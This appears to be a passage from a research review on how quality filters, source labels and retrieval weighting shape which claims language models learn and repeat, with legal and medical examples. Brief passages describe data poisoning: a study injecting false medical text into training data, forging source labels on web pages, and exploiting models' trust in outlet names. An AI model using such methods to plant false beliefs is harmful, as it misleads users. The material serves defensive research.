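A quality classifier would give a score of 0.8 to a kind of text that makes up 2% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web, whether or not the text is accurate. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found that stricter filtering usually raised benchmark scores but often made models worse at predicting the reference set itself. They concluded that these classifiers mostly remove bad text, and that the "quality" the classifiers measure is closer to similarity of style or subject.

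Style can change the score even when the content is meant to stay the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Their abstract says about 7%, which is closer to their result for a different classifier. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the 7%.

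### Whether the scores track accuracy

Only one study seems to have compared a quality filter with ratings of factual reliability. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which OpenAI had trained to separate Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from ordinary web text. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers considered reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. The fact-checkers rated outlets rather than individual articles, and the filter was simpler than current ones, so the result may not apply to FineWeb-Edu or Olmo 3. But newer classifiers also learn from examples or ratings that don't indicate whether a text is true.

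*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) warns that its filter doesn't check facts and so may keep misinformation. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports scoring documents on factual accuracy, among other qualities, but a model that scores a document may have learned the same errors from other pages.

People can check facts thoroughly in a small dataset. For *SMOL* (2025), a collection of translated texts, three people rated each of 584 documents for accuracy and explained their ratings with sources. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.82 to 0.87). At ten minutes per rating, the same audit of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would take about 2.4 million working years. A developer could still audit a random sample from each quality tier to learn whether high-scoring documents contain fewer errors.

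### Dropping and repeating documents

Olmo 3 divides its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. It then removes low-scoring documents and repeats the best-scoring ones. In one example, it discards the bottom 40% and includes the top 5% seven times. Suppose ten plainly written pages state a rule correctly and appear once each, while two polished pages contain the same error and appear seven times each. The model then trains on 14 false statements and 10 correct ones.

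Dropping documents also costs information, and training can tolerate some random errors. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use a standard result about learning from yes-or-no labels. If a share η of the labels is randomly reversed, *D* examples are worth about

*D*(1 − 2η)²

correct ones. When 10% are wrong, the data are worth 64% of the same number of clean examples. A perfect filter that removed only the errors would raise this to 90%. But a filter that removed every error along with half of the correct examples would leave only 45%, which is worse than not filtering at all.

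The formula assumes that errors are random. In Krestnikov's experiments, models learned coherent errors as readily as correct solutions, so more data with the same mixture would not help. Filtering is therefore most useful against errors that many pages share. But a quality classifier has no particular way to detect these errors, especially when the pages are well written.

### Adding primary legal texts

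A developer who can't identify the errors in secondary sources can try to outweigh them with primary texts. Court opinions and statutes have no copyright in the United States, so access to opinions isn't the main obstacle, and *The Pile* already included many of them. Local court orders are harder to collect because they are scattered across many websites, and the main citators, which would flag overruled cases such as *Roe*, are commercial products.

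Legal text can make up a large part of a small corpus. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian model whose training data were 24% legal and legislative documents, or about 4.8 billion tokens. Larger models need much more text. *Manacá-1B* cites evidence that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, but four passes over its legal collection would make up only 0.3% of Olmo 3's main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. The Olmo 3 developers save small, valuable sources for a later stage with 100 billion tokens, where a single pass over the same legal collection would make up almost 5%.

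It is unknown whether this would make legal answers more accurate, because no published experiment seems to have compared models that differ only in how much primary legal text their training data contained. Such an experiment would need some questions whose answers depend on later amendments and overrulings, and others, like the Pennsylvania question, whose correct answer is that no general rule exists. More primary text should help most when a model has to state what a particular statute says, but it could do harm if the added text is out of date.

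### Checking against a trusted reference

Medicine has large databases that software can use to check claims. Alber and colleagues (2025) first showed why such checks might be necessary. They added false medical text amounting to 0.001% of a training set. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

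NYU Langone, the medical center that led the study, reported that its researchers had altered *The Pile* and had also injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4. The second claim can't be right, because outside researchers have no access to GPT-4's training data.

The team's remedy was to check a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of terms and the relations between them, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software breaks each answer into statements of such relations and looks for them in the graph. This method caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines this detection rate with precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. The two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged answers was a false alarm.

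This screen checked the model's answers, not its training documents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that having experts check an entire training set would be impractical. Software could apply the graph to training documents, but if errors are rarer there than in the test answers, a larger share of the warnings would be false. The software might also remove new findings that are not yet in the graph. Legal documents would be even harder to screen, because legal rules often depend on dates, courts and exceptions that don't fit into a simple link between two terms. For narrow legal questions, such as which courts require an AI disclosure, a checked table could serve as the reference.

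### What filtering can remove by mistake

Filters can exclude some writers more than others. Gururangan and colleagues applied the GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and found that articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. A small local newspaper may have the only accurate report for answering a question about a county court.

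The gains from FineWeb-Edu show that a model can improve on general tests even after more than 90% of its web text is removed. But those tests probably measure little knowledge of obscure facts, which a developer can lose by deleting one page. Removing copies, by contrast, gives rare facts a larger share of the data. The Olmo 3 team cut its web documents from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, which quadrupled the share of any page that had no copies. That could help considerably, because the training needed to learn a fact rises steeply as its share falls.

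A model that has never seen a common error may also fail to recognise it. There seems to be no direct test of this for factual errors, and the closest evidence concerns offensive language. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text from training data made models less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were generally worse than those trained on FineWeb at predicting text from Reddit and 4chan, where a model might see many popular misconceptions.

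However, a model can learn about an error from a page that corrects it. In the experiment on Australian bushfires, models trained on corrected posts rarely repeated the false claim about arson arrests. Developers may therefore be able to keep common errors in the corpus if the surrounding text identifies them as errors.

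## Labelling training documents with their source

A page that corrects an error can teach a model to recognise that error, but someone has to write a correction for each one. Training on documents labelled with their source, which researchers call metadata conditioning, takes less work. Before training, software adds a short description to each document, usually its web address. The developer can then keep pages that a strict filter would drop. If pages from one site usually agree with the rest of the training text and pages from another often don't, the model could learn to give the two sites different weight.

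Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text itself. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a sum over the possible sources:

*P*(next word | text) = Σ *P*(next word | text, source) × *P*(source | text).

Suppose a phrase about AI disclosure continues with "mandatory" 10% of the time on courts' websites and 60% of the time on marketing blogs. If the text so far has an 80% chance of coming from a court, the model gives "mandatory" a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. A few breezy sentences might lower that chance to 10%, raising the probability of "mandatory" to 55%. If a label named the court as the source, the model could keep the probability of "mandatory" at 10% whatever the style.

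Researchers have claimed three separate benefits for labels:

- *Faster learning*: the model learns more from the same amount of text.
- *Steering*: a user can change the model's answers by putting a label in front of the question.
- *Belief*: the model absorbs more of what reliable sources say, and this affects its answers even when the question carries no label.

Only the claim about belief concerns the weighing of sources. The largest experiments have tested the other two.

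### Random tags and invented names

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested the claim about belief directly. A model already associates real names such as Wikipedia with certain kinds of text, so the researchers used random six-character strings, called tags, to represent sources. They also replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases.

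The first stage of training combined definitions, which link an alias to a person, with separate documents containing questions and answers about the alias. A definition with the reliable tag might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and the answers would describe xyz as a queen. A definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, but the answers would describe abc as having lived in the UK.

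The second stage contained only definitions, with new people and new aliases. For example, a definition with the reliable tag might identify "bgn" as Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag might identify "qwe" as Curie. No other document mentioned bgn or qwe, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was worth learning. The researchers then asked untagged questions, such as what qwe did for a living. They counted "scientist" as correct, because the definitions under both tags were true in this stage.

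The researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a dataset of 4,000 people, with six questions about each. In the first stage, 1,000 people had definitions with the reliable tag and 1,000 had definitions with the unreliable one. In the second stage, each tag was attached to the definitions of 320 more people. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new random strings.

After the second stage, the model answered questions about aliases like bgn more accurately than questions about aliases like qwe. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". The differences were larger on questions that directly asked whom an alias stood for, although overall accuracy was lower. Nothing in the training procedure rewarded the model for treating the new definitions differently. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025),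 stresses that the training penalty is the same for every statement, whatever its tag. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn from each source without a special procedure for doing so.

The researchers introduced some of the second-stage definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked whom these aliases stood for, the model did better than it had with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on both stages' documents together. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to treat two familiar sources differently, but not that it will believe a source with a good record more than an unfamiliar one.

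### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In the main experiment, the tags predicted perfectly whether a definition would agree with the answers. The researchers also tried less accurate tags. The model correctly ignored tags that were right half the time. As the tags became more informative, it favoured definitions with the reliable tag more strongly. When the tags were right about 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. The training text contained several answers about each alias, so the model was giving the source's record more weight than direct evidence about the claim.

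The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. This may be partly because the task depends on facts that small models don't know, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. The researchers also found the effect in language models from three other families, including LLaMA 2 7B. It appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on lists of numbers and in a network that classified images.

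By contrast, increasing the batch size, the number of documents processed before each adjustment of the weights, weakened the effect, which practically vanished when a single batch held the whole training set. But with large batches the models also learned everything else less well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The effect also depended on word order. It was clear when a definition gave the alias before the person's name, as in "xyz Cleopatra", but mostly disappeared when the name came first. This matches a known weakness of language models, which often fail to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". A correct rule on a well-labelled page might therefore help with a question phrased in one direction but not the other.

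### Possible explanations

One explanation is that training with small batches tends to lead to weights at which different documents produce similar adjustments. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag might therefore move the weights in the same direction as learning the correct answers about that person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this before the model had trained on any second-stage definitions. The adjustments for definitions and answers were more alike when the definitions had the reliable tag, but it remains unclear why.

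Alternatively, the model may store definitions from the two sources differently and learn to look up only the reliable ones. To check, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it answered a question about an alias, and trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had come with the definition. The classifier failed with the standard word order. The model was therefore probably not checking the tag when it answered, but it could still have learned to search only where it stores reliable definitions.

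One tag may also have come to mean something like "this is true" and the other "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why other training documents agree with it. Both accounts describe the result well, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that the first would have been enough to predict it.

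The classifier's failure suggests that a model may absorb a claim because of where it came from and later have no usable record of the source. A developer who wants the model to name its sources would need to train that ability separately.

### A test on GPT-3

Berglund, Stickland, Balesni and colleagues tested a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in *Taken out of context* (2023). They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of them, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one of the two news sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

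| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

This effect is large, but the task was easier. The model had to choose between two versions of a description and repeat one, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had to combine a definition with what it knew about the person. When Berglund and colleagues asked the model to behave as the reliable source described, rather than recite the description, their early results were inconclusive.

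The experiment also measured only which source the model followed, not how confident it was in each answer. If TechNews is right 75% of the time and BusinessNews is right otherwise, the best guess is always TechNews, so following it in 92% of answers is nearly ideal. A well-calibrated model would still be only about 75% sure of each answer.

Li and colleagues also tested belief, in an experiment with invented newspapers, and found that models favored the newspaper that agreed with most other documents. All three teams fine-tuned existing models on small artificial datasets. The largest of these models, GPT-3, dates from 2020 and was tested before the published version of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' paper appeared. It is still unknown whether the effect is stronger or weaker in current models, which are trained on trillions of tokens of real text.

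### Junk data and storage capacity

Labels can also help a model remember facts that no document contradicts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of information models can store about invented people. For example, a birth date chosen at random from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

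Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk to the useful biographies so that it made up seven of every eight training tokens. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would mean a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. Repeating the facts more often recovered only part of the lost capacity. With 300 exposures per fact, capacity was still three times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 exposures it was 1.3 times lower.

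Putting one special token at the start of every useful document reduced the loss in storage capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The 100-million-parameter model would then store about 50 million bits, ten times as many as without the token. No one told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. A real web address is a less clear signal, since a site can contain both useful pages and junk.

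This is strong evidence that labels can help models learn, but it doesn't show that they affect which of two conflicting claims a model believes. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, the documents were useful because the same people kept appearing in them, not because they agreed with other text. The result still matters for rare legal facts. A county court's rule may appear on only a few pages, and a label that distinguishes those pages from the surrounding junk could help a model retain it.

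### Web addresses in ordinary training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled real web documents with their sites' actual domain names. Their method, MeCo, puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without labels, so that the model also works when a user gives none. The model is trained to predict only the document's text, not the label.

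A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of labelled text, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same text without labels. Training without labels took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labelling reduced the data needed by a third. The method also helped models of up to eight billion parameters.

Random codes worked as well as domain names. The labels evidently only had to show which documents came from the same source, without using a familiar name such as "wikipedia.org". Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why labelling might help, of which only the first would support the claim about belief: the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may organise what it learns better without learning how good any source is.

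Of the study's ten tests, TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, comes closest to testing belief. The labelled model scored 38.5%, the unlabelled model 35.2%, and the unlabelled model with more data 37.8%. The labelled model's higher score could be due to chance, because the benchmark is small and the researchers trained each model only once.

Steering the labelled model with a web address had clearer effects. Gao and colleagues put different addresses in front of questions from a test of common-sense knowledge. The model answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan. Even invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, could improve the results. The model's weights were the same in every case, so these differences show what kind of document it was imitating, but not whose claims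 it would repeat if sources disagreed and the user gave no address.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of document label by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without labels on 100 billion. Labels for quality or for topic and format gave no such benefit, and adding a quality score to the web address cancelled the gain.

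The benefit of addresses also depended on the prompt. When each test question followed five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for the unlabelled one. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Higuchi and colleagues had found a similar pattern with artificial languages, and proposed that a model needs enough text to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Someone who types a short question about a court rule may therefore benefit little.

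Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from MeCo. The model they trained on MeCo's schedule averaged 46.7% with worked examples, the same as their unlabelled model. They mention differences in the data, the models and the testing software as possible reasons. Web addresses did help under their own schedule, which mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025), a follow-up, changed the conclusion about quality scores. It tested more detailed labels and labels placed after the text. The unlabelled model again averaged 46.7%.

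| Label | Average score, label before the text | Average score, label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality in three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality as a two-digit score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format in 576 categories | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Putting detailed quality scores before the text saved about as much training data as putting web addresses there. The earlier study had rounded the same scores to 3, 4 or 5, which discarded most of the information. However, the scores come from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which doesn't rate accuracy.

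At least one developer has used labels in a large production model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters whose training documents began with labels giving their content type, language, domain and source. The developers published training comparisons only for other design choices, so the effect of the labels at that scale is unknown.

### Choosing labels and a schedule

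Published results are only a partial guide to the choices a developer must make when teaching a model to weigh sources, because they measure general test scores.

Web addresses are the labels with the best results so far, and they take no extra work to collect because crawlers already record them. For law, a developer could also label the type of document, the jurisdiction and the date, which would distinguish court orders from commentary and current rules from repealed ones. Adding more labels doesn't always help. In the November study, combining the address with the detailed quality score gave no lasting gain over either alone.

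Gao and colleagues got similar scores from labelling documents with full web addresses and with domain names, but lower scores from using only endings such as "org". A broad label can also hide differences in reliability. Suppose that 90% of the claims on a law school's website come from professors, who are right 98% of the time, and 10% come from student posts, which are right 60% of the time. The whole site is right 94.2% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 16, but a student post has a ratio of only 1.5. Labelling each section of the site separately would fix this, but a model can learn very little about a section's reliability from five pages. Using the domain and the document type together might be a reasonable compromise.

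A label placed before the text can influence how the model processes everything that follows, while a label placed after it makes the model predict the source or quality from what it has read. In the November study, labels placed after the text saved at most about 20% of the data, compared with 40% for the best labels placed before it. Khalifa and colleagues have also tried document identifiers in several positions, but their aim was to enable a model to cite its training documents.

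Gao and colleagues found in early tests that training the model to predict the label, by including it in the training loss, slightly hurt the model's later scores. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash included the labels in the loss for the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then stopped including them, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use them.

Training needs to include some unlabelled documents. When Gao and colleagues labelled every document throughout training, the model's average score when tested without labels fell to 50.3%, well below that of the ordinary model. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents from the start gave 56.4%, almost as high as the score from saving them for the end. Mixing them in also lets developers test the model without labels at any point in training.

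To test whether any of these choices affects belief, a developer could train two models on the same conflicting claims, one with labels and one without, and question both without labels. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a suitable design, though for questions whose answers depend on the country. It compares models trained with and without labels, testing each with and without labels in the prompt. This separates the effect of labels in training from the effect of labels in the prompt.

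### Accurate labels on false claims

Even a correct label describes the whole source, which can still contain false claims. The Pennsylvania bar associations are reputable, and their joint opinion is the right place to look for their advice on AI, but it misreports the penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*. A model that learned to trust everything under the associations' web address would accept both the advice and the error. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result with 95% reliable tags suggests that it might accept the error even if other documents gave the correct penalty.

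*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark whose creators, Ashkinaze and colleagues, identify this as a central weakness of giving each source a single rating. The benchmark also separates two failures that look alike in a model's output. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge correctly but not use that estimate. Better labels might fix only the first failure.

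Ordinary test sets can hide the weakness. If each publisher's articles are either all true or all false, a model can get a perfect score by learning the publishers' names. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) recommends collecting both true and false items from the same publisher, for instance by using articles it later corrected or retracted as the false items. A legal equivalent would be accurate and inaccurate summaries from the same law firm's website.

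Reliability in these experiments also means agreement with other training text, so a widely shared mistake can mislead a model as it can mislead truth-discovery algorithms. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way. As with those algorithms, a set of answers checked against statutes and court opinions could help. If the developer added these answers to the training text, the model would learn to judge sources by how well they agree with them.

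### Forged labels and hidden copies

If labels affect what a model believes, people will have a reason to fake them. In MeCo, the label is ordinary text at the top of the document, so someone writing a web page could put a court's address in the opening line. They could also imitate a court's style without faking the label. *Steerable by Design* proposes giving the model its labels through a separate channel that it can read but the document's text can't alter. The channel carries descriptions of a text's content, but it could also carry web addresses. This would stop a page from overwriting its label, but the developer would still have to make sure the label was right, and a false summary posted on a reputable site would still get a genuine label.

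Studies of models that judge news raise the same concern. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls reliability labels could manipulate a fact-checking model. It argues that these labels should not decide verdicts, partly because people dispute the labels themselves. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text already associate news outlets' names with different levels of credibility. Someone could exploit these associations to make false content look respectable.

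Finally, a web address doesn't show where a page got its information. Paxton and Twinladder have different addresses, so a model trained with these labels would treat their identical claims about Pennsylvania as coming from two sources. It might learn that two sites tend to make the same mistakes, but only if they share many pages where it can detect those mistakes. A developer could use existing duplicate-detection software to add a second label for groups of near-copies, but the software would still miss reworded copies.

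## Weighing conflicting documents when answering

Labels attached during training can't show that Paxton's and Twinladder's identical claims share an origin. A system that searches the web to answer a question may detect the shared origin by comparing the two pages. Its developers can also change how it weighs sources without retraining the model.

### A procedure for retrieved documents

Such a system can work in five steps, each of which involves a choice.

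1. *Collect documents.* Software can rank all pages together or search each source separately. Separate searches keep one busy site from crowding out the rest, but they take more computation.
2. *Group documents that derive from one source.* Software can compare wording, names and numbers, or it can follow each page's citations. Comparing text is quicker, but citations can reveal a common origin that rewording hides.
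3. *Attach a reliability estimate to each group.* The estimate can come from a fixed ranking of source types, an audit of past claims or agreement with other sources.
4. *Weigh the answers.* The language model can read everything and decide, or ordinary software can calculate a result from the estimates.
5. *Report disagreement.* The developer has to decide how probable or how serious a rival answer must be before the system mentions it.

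Suppose a search about Pennsylvania returns short entries from Paxton and Twinladder that list a statewide disclosure mandate, and a Montgomery McCracken guide that states none exists. Suppose also that each short entry has a reliability of 0.65, the guide has a reliability of 0.85, and the prior odds are even. If the system treats all three sources as independent, the odds of a statewide mandate are 1.857²/5.667, or 0.61, a probability of 38%. If it counts the two matching entries as one source, the probability falls to 25%. A third copy, with every copy counted separately, would raise the probability to 53% and reverse the answer. After grouping the copies, the system should answer that there is no statewide rule and add that some websites claim one without citing it.

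Grouping can require following citations through several pages. In one example from *LaunderBench* (2026), a test for AI research agents, every page about a place called Veramoor gives 1204 as its founding year. The citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. In one version of the test, every page cites the post directly. In another, two separate chains of pages lead to it, so software that checks only the first citation on each page would find two different sources.

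Reliability can also influence which documents the model reads. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each page's relevance score by a reliability score. A page with relevance 0.9 and reliability 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank below a page with relevance 0.7 and reliability 0.9, which would score 0.63. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility without human labels, based on how much the retrieved documents differ from one another. If similarity counts in a document's favor, the only page that corrects a common error could get the lowest score.

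### Which types of source models prefer

Many systems leave it to the language model to weigh conflicting documents. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how the type of source affects a model's choice between two such documents. They invented 373 entities, including people, buildings and companies, and made 7,440 pairs of tables about them. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

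Each prompt showed both tables and asked the model to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the two letters and scaled them to add up to 100%. They did this once without sources and once with a source named for each table. The preference for A's source over B's is

preference = *P*(A, with sources) − *P*(A, without sources).

If a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources and 70% when A comes from an agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. Because many models favor an answer for its position in the prompt, the researchers also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

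Eleven of the 13 models preferred institutional sources (government and newspapers) to individual ones (named people and social media accounts). In the combined ranking, government came first, newspapers came second, and the two kinds of individual source tied for third. All the models preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

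The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated the same preference they had shown in the main test, but more strongly. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat sources therefore has to test it on conflicting documents.

The invented tables gave no way to tell which answer was true, so declining to answer would have been reasonable. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it less than 15% of the probability on average, even when the sources were named.

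### Real names, subjects and content

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models' preferences among real sources by showing them pairs of items with the same content under different source names and asking which was better. The preferences depended heavily on the subject. The models preferred the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. A good system should behave this way, because a medical journal's reputation is weak evidence about the quality of research on image recognition.

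Other preferences had no such justification. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Some models also weighed a source differently depending on whether its age was given as a founding year ("established in") or as a number of years. Someone could exploit the sensitivity to names by choosing a name that resembles a trusted outlet's. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

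A document's content also affects whether a model's answer agrees with it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that answer yes or no to controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for each side, in both orders, and counted how often its answer agreed with each paragraph. A paragraph's relevance to the question mattered most. Features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, made little difference. When the researchers asked models directly whether a paragraph was convincing, the replies barely correlated with how often the models' answers agreed with that paragraph.

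This could help a short entry like Paxton's, which matches the question more closely than the bar associations' long opinion.

### One post shown twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could overcome the preference for government sources. They set one government table against multiple social media tables that all gave the same conflicting answer, and measured how much the preference changed from when there was only one social media table.

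| Social media evidence | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.90 points |
| The same two accounts, named together on one table | 6.17 points |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 points |

With two separate tables, all 13 models switched to the social media answer. Switching can be correct, depending on how reliable the sources are. An agency with a reliability of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4. Two independent accounts with a reliability of 0.6 each have a combined ratio of 2.25, so a model should prefer the agency's answer. If the accounts have a reliability of 0.7 each, their combined ratio is 5.4, and a model should prefer their answer.

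In the other two results, the models did make a mistake by responding mainly to how often the text appeared. Naming both accounts on one table changed the preference by less than a fifth as much as giving each account its own table, even though the evidence is the same. Showing one account's table twice adds no evidence, but it had almost the full effect of adding a second account. Repeating a table with no source also made the models prefer it to a table with a named source.

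The researchers added an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, including the sentence "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests that the format of guidance about sources matters. Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made better use of a table listing where each report came from than of an instruction, while phi4 ignored both.

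The results also suggest merging copies into one entry before the model reads them, a simple remedy that needs no training. The software has to group documents correctly. If it merges two independent reports, the model will probably give the second one too little weight, as it did when two accounts shared a table.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to answer as if a repeated table had appeared only once. They used a fixed copy of the model as the teacher and an identical copy as the student, to which they added a small set of weights that training adjusts. For each example, they prepared one prompt with two conflicting tables and a second prompt that repeated one of those tables.

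The training penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

It is zero when the two sets match. With *T* for the teacher's answer probabilities and *S* for the student's, the penalty is

0.2 × *D*(*T*, no repetition ‖ *S*, no repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(*T*, no repetition ‖ *S*, repetition).

The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's, which preserves the original source preferences. The term weighted 0.8 compares the student's answer to the repeated prompt with the teacher's answer to the prompt without repetition, and penalises the student if the extra copy changes its answer.

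Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's answer 70% and an individual's answer 30%. The student matches these probabilities when nothing is repeated, but gives the newspaper's answer only 40% when the individual's table appears twice. The term for ordinary prompts is therefore 0. The divergence for the repeated prompt is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6), or 0.184, so the total penalty is 0.147. Training reduces the penalty by raising the 40% toward 70%. If this also changed the student's answers to ordinary prompts, the term for those prompts would rise above 0 and penalize the change.

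The training examples covered 12 invented entities and used only newspapers and individuals as sources. After the main training, the researchers ran 200 more steps with only the term for ordinary prompts. They then tested the model on the other 361 entities with government and social media sources, prompting it to consider credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

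| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, repetition bias fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the comparison with social media, bias fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government sources almost tripled, so the method did not simply preserve the original ranking. The improvement reflects both the training and the new prompt.

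The researchers acknowledge that removing duplicates would have worked equally well on their tables, though real documents are harder to match. They don't know whether the training carries over to ordinary text or to conflicts in which one answer is more plausible. Their models chose a letter without reasoning first, and all the material was in English. It is also unclear whether the trained model still gives enough weight to a genuine second source. It treated two accounts more similarly whether they shared a table or had separate ones, but it could still have given both too little weight.

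### Giving the model credibility labels

Other researchers have tried to supply the reliability estimates that models lack. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, labelled each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility. With 3 for high and 1 for low, their formula is

credibility = min(max(*R* − ⌊*T*/*h*⌋, 1), *S*),

where *R* is the document's relevance, *T* is its age when the user asks the question, *h* is how long news on the subject stays current, and *S* is the reliability of the source. The brackets around *T*/*h* mean rounding down. If news on a subject stays current for one month, a highly relevant article that is six weeks old drops from 3 to 2. If it comes from an unreliable source, its final score is 1.

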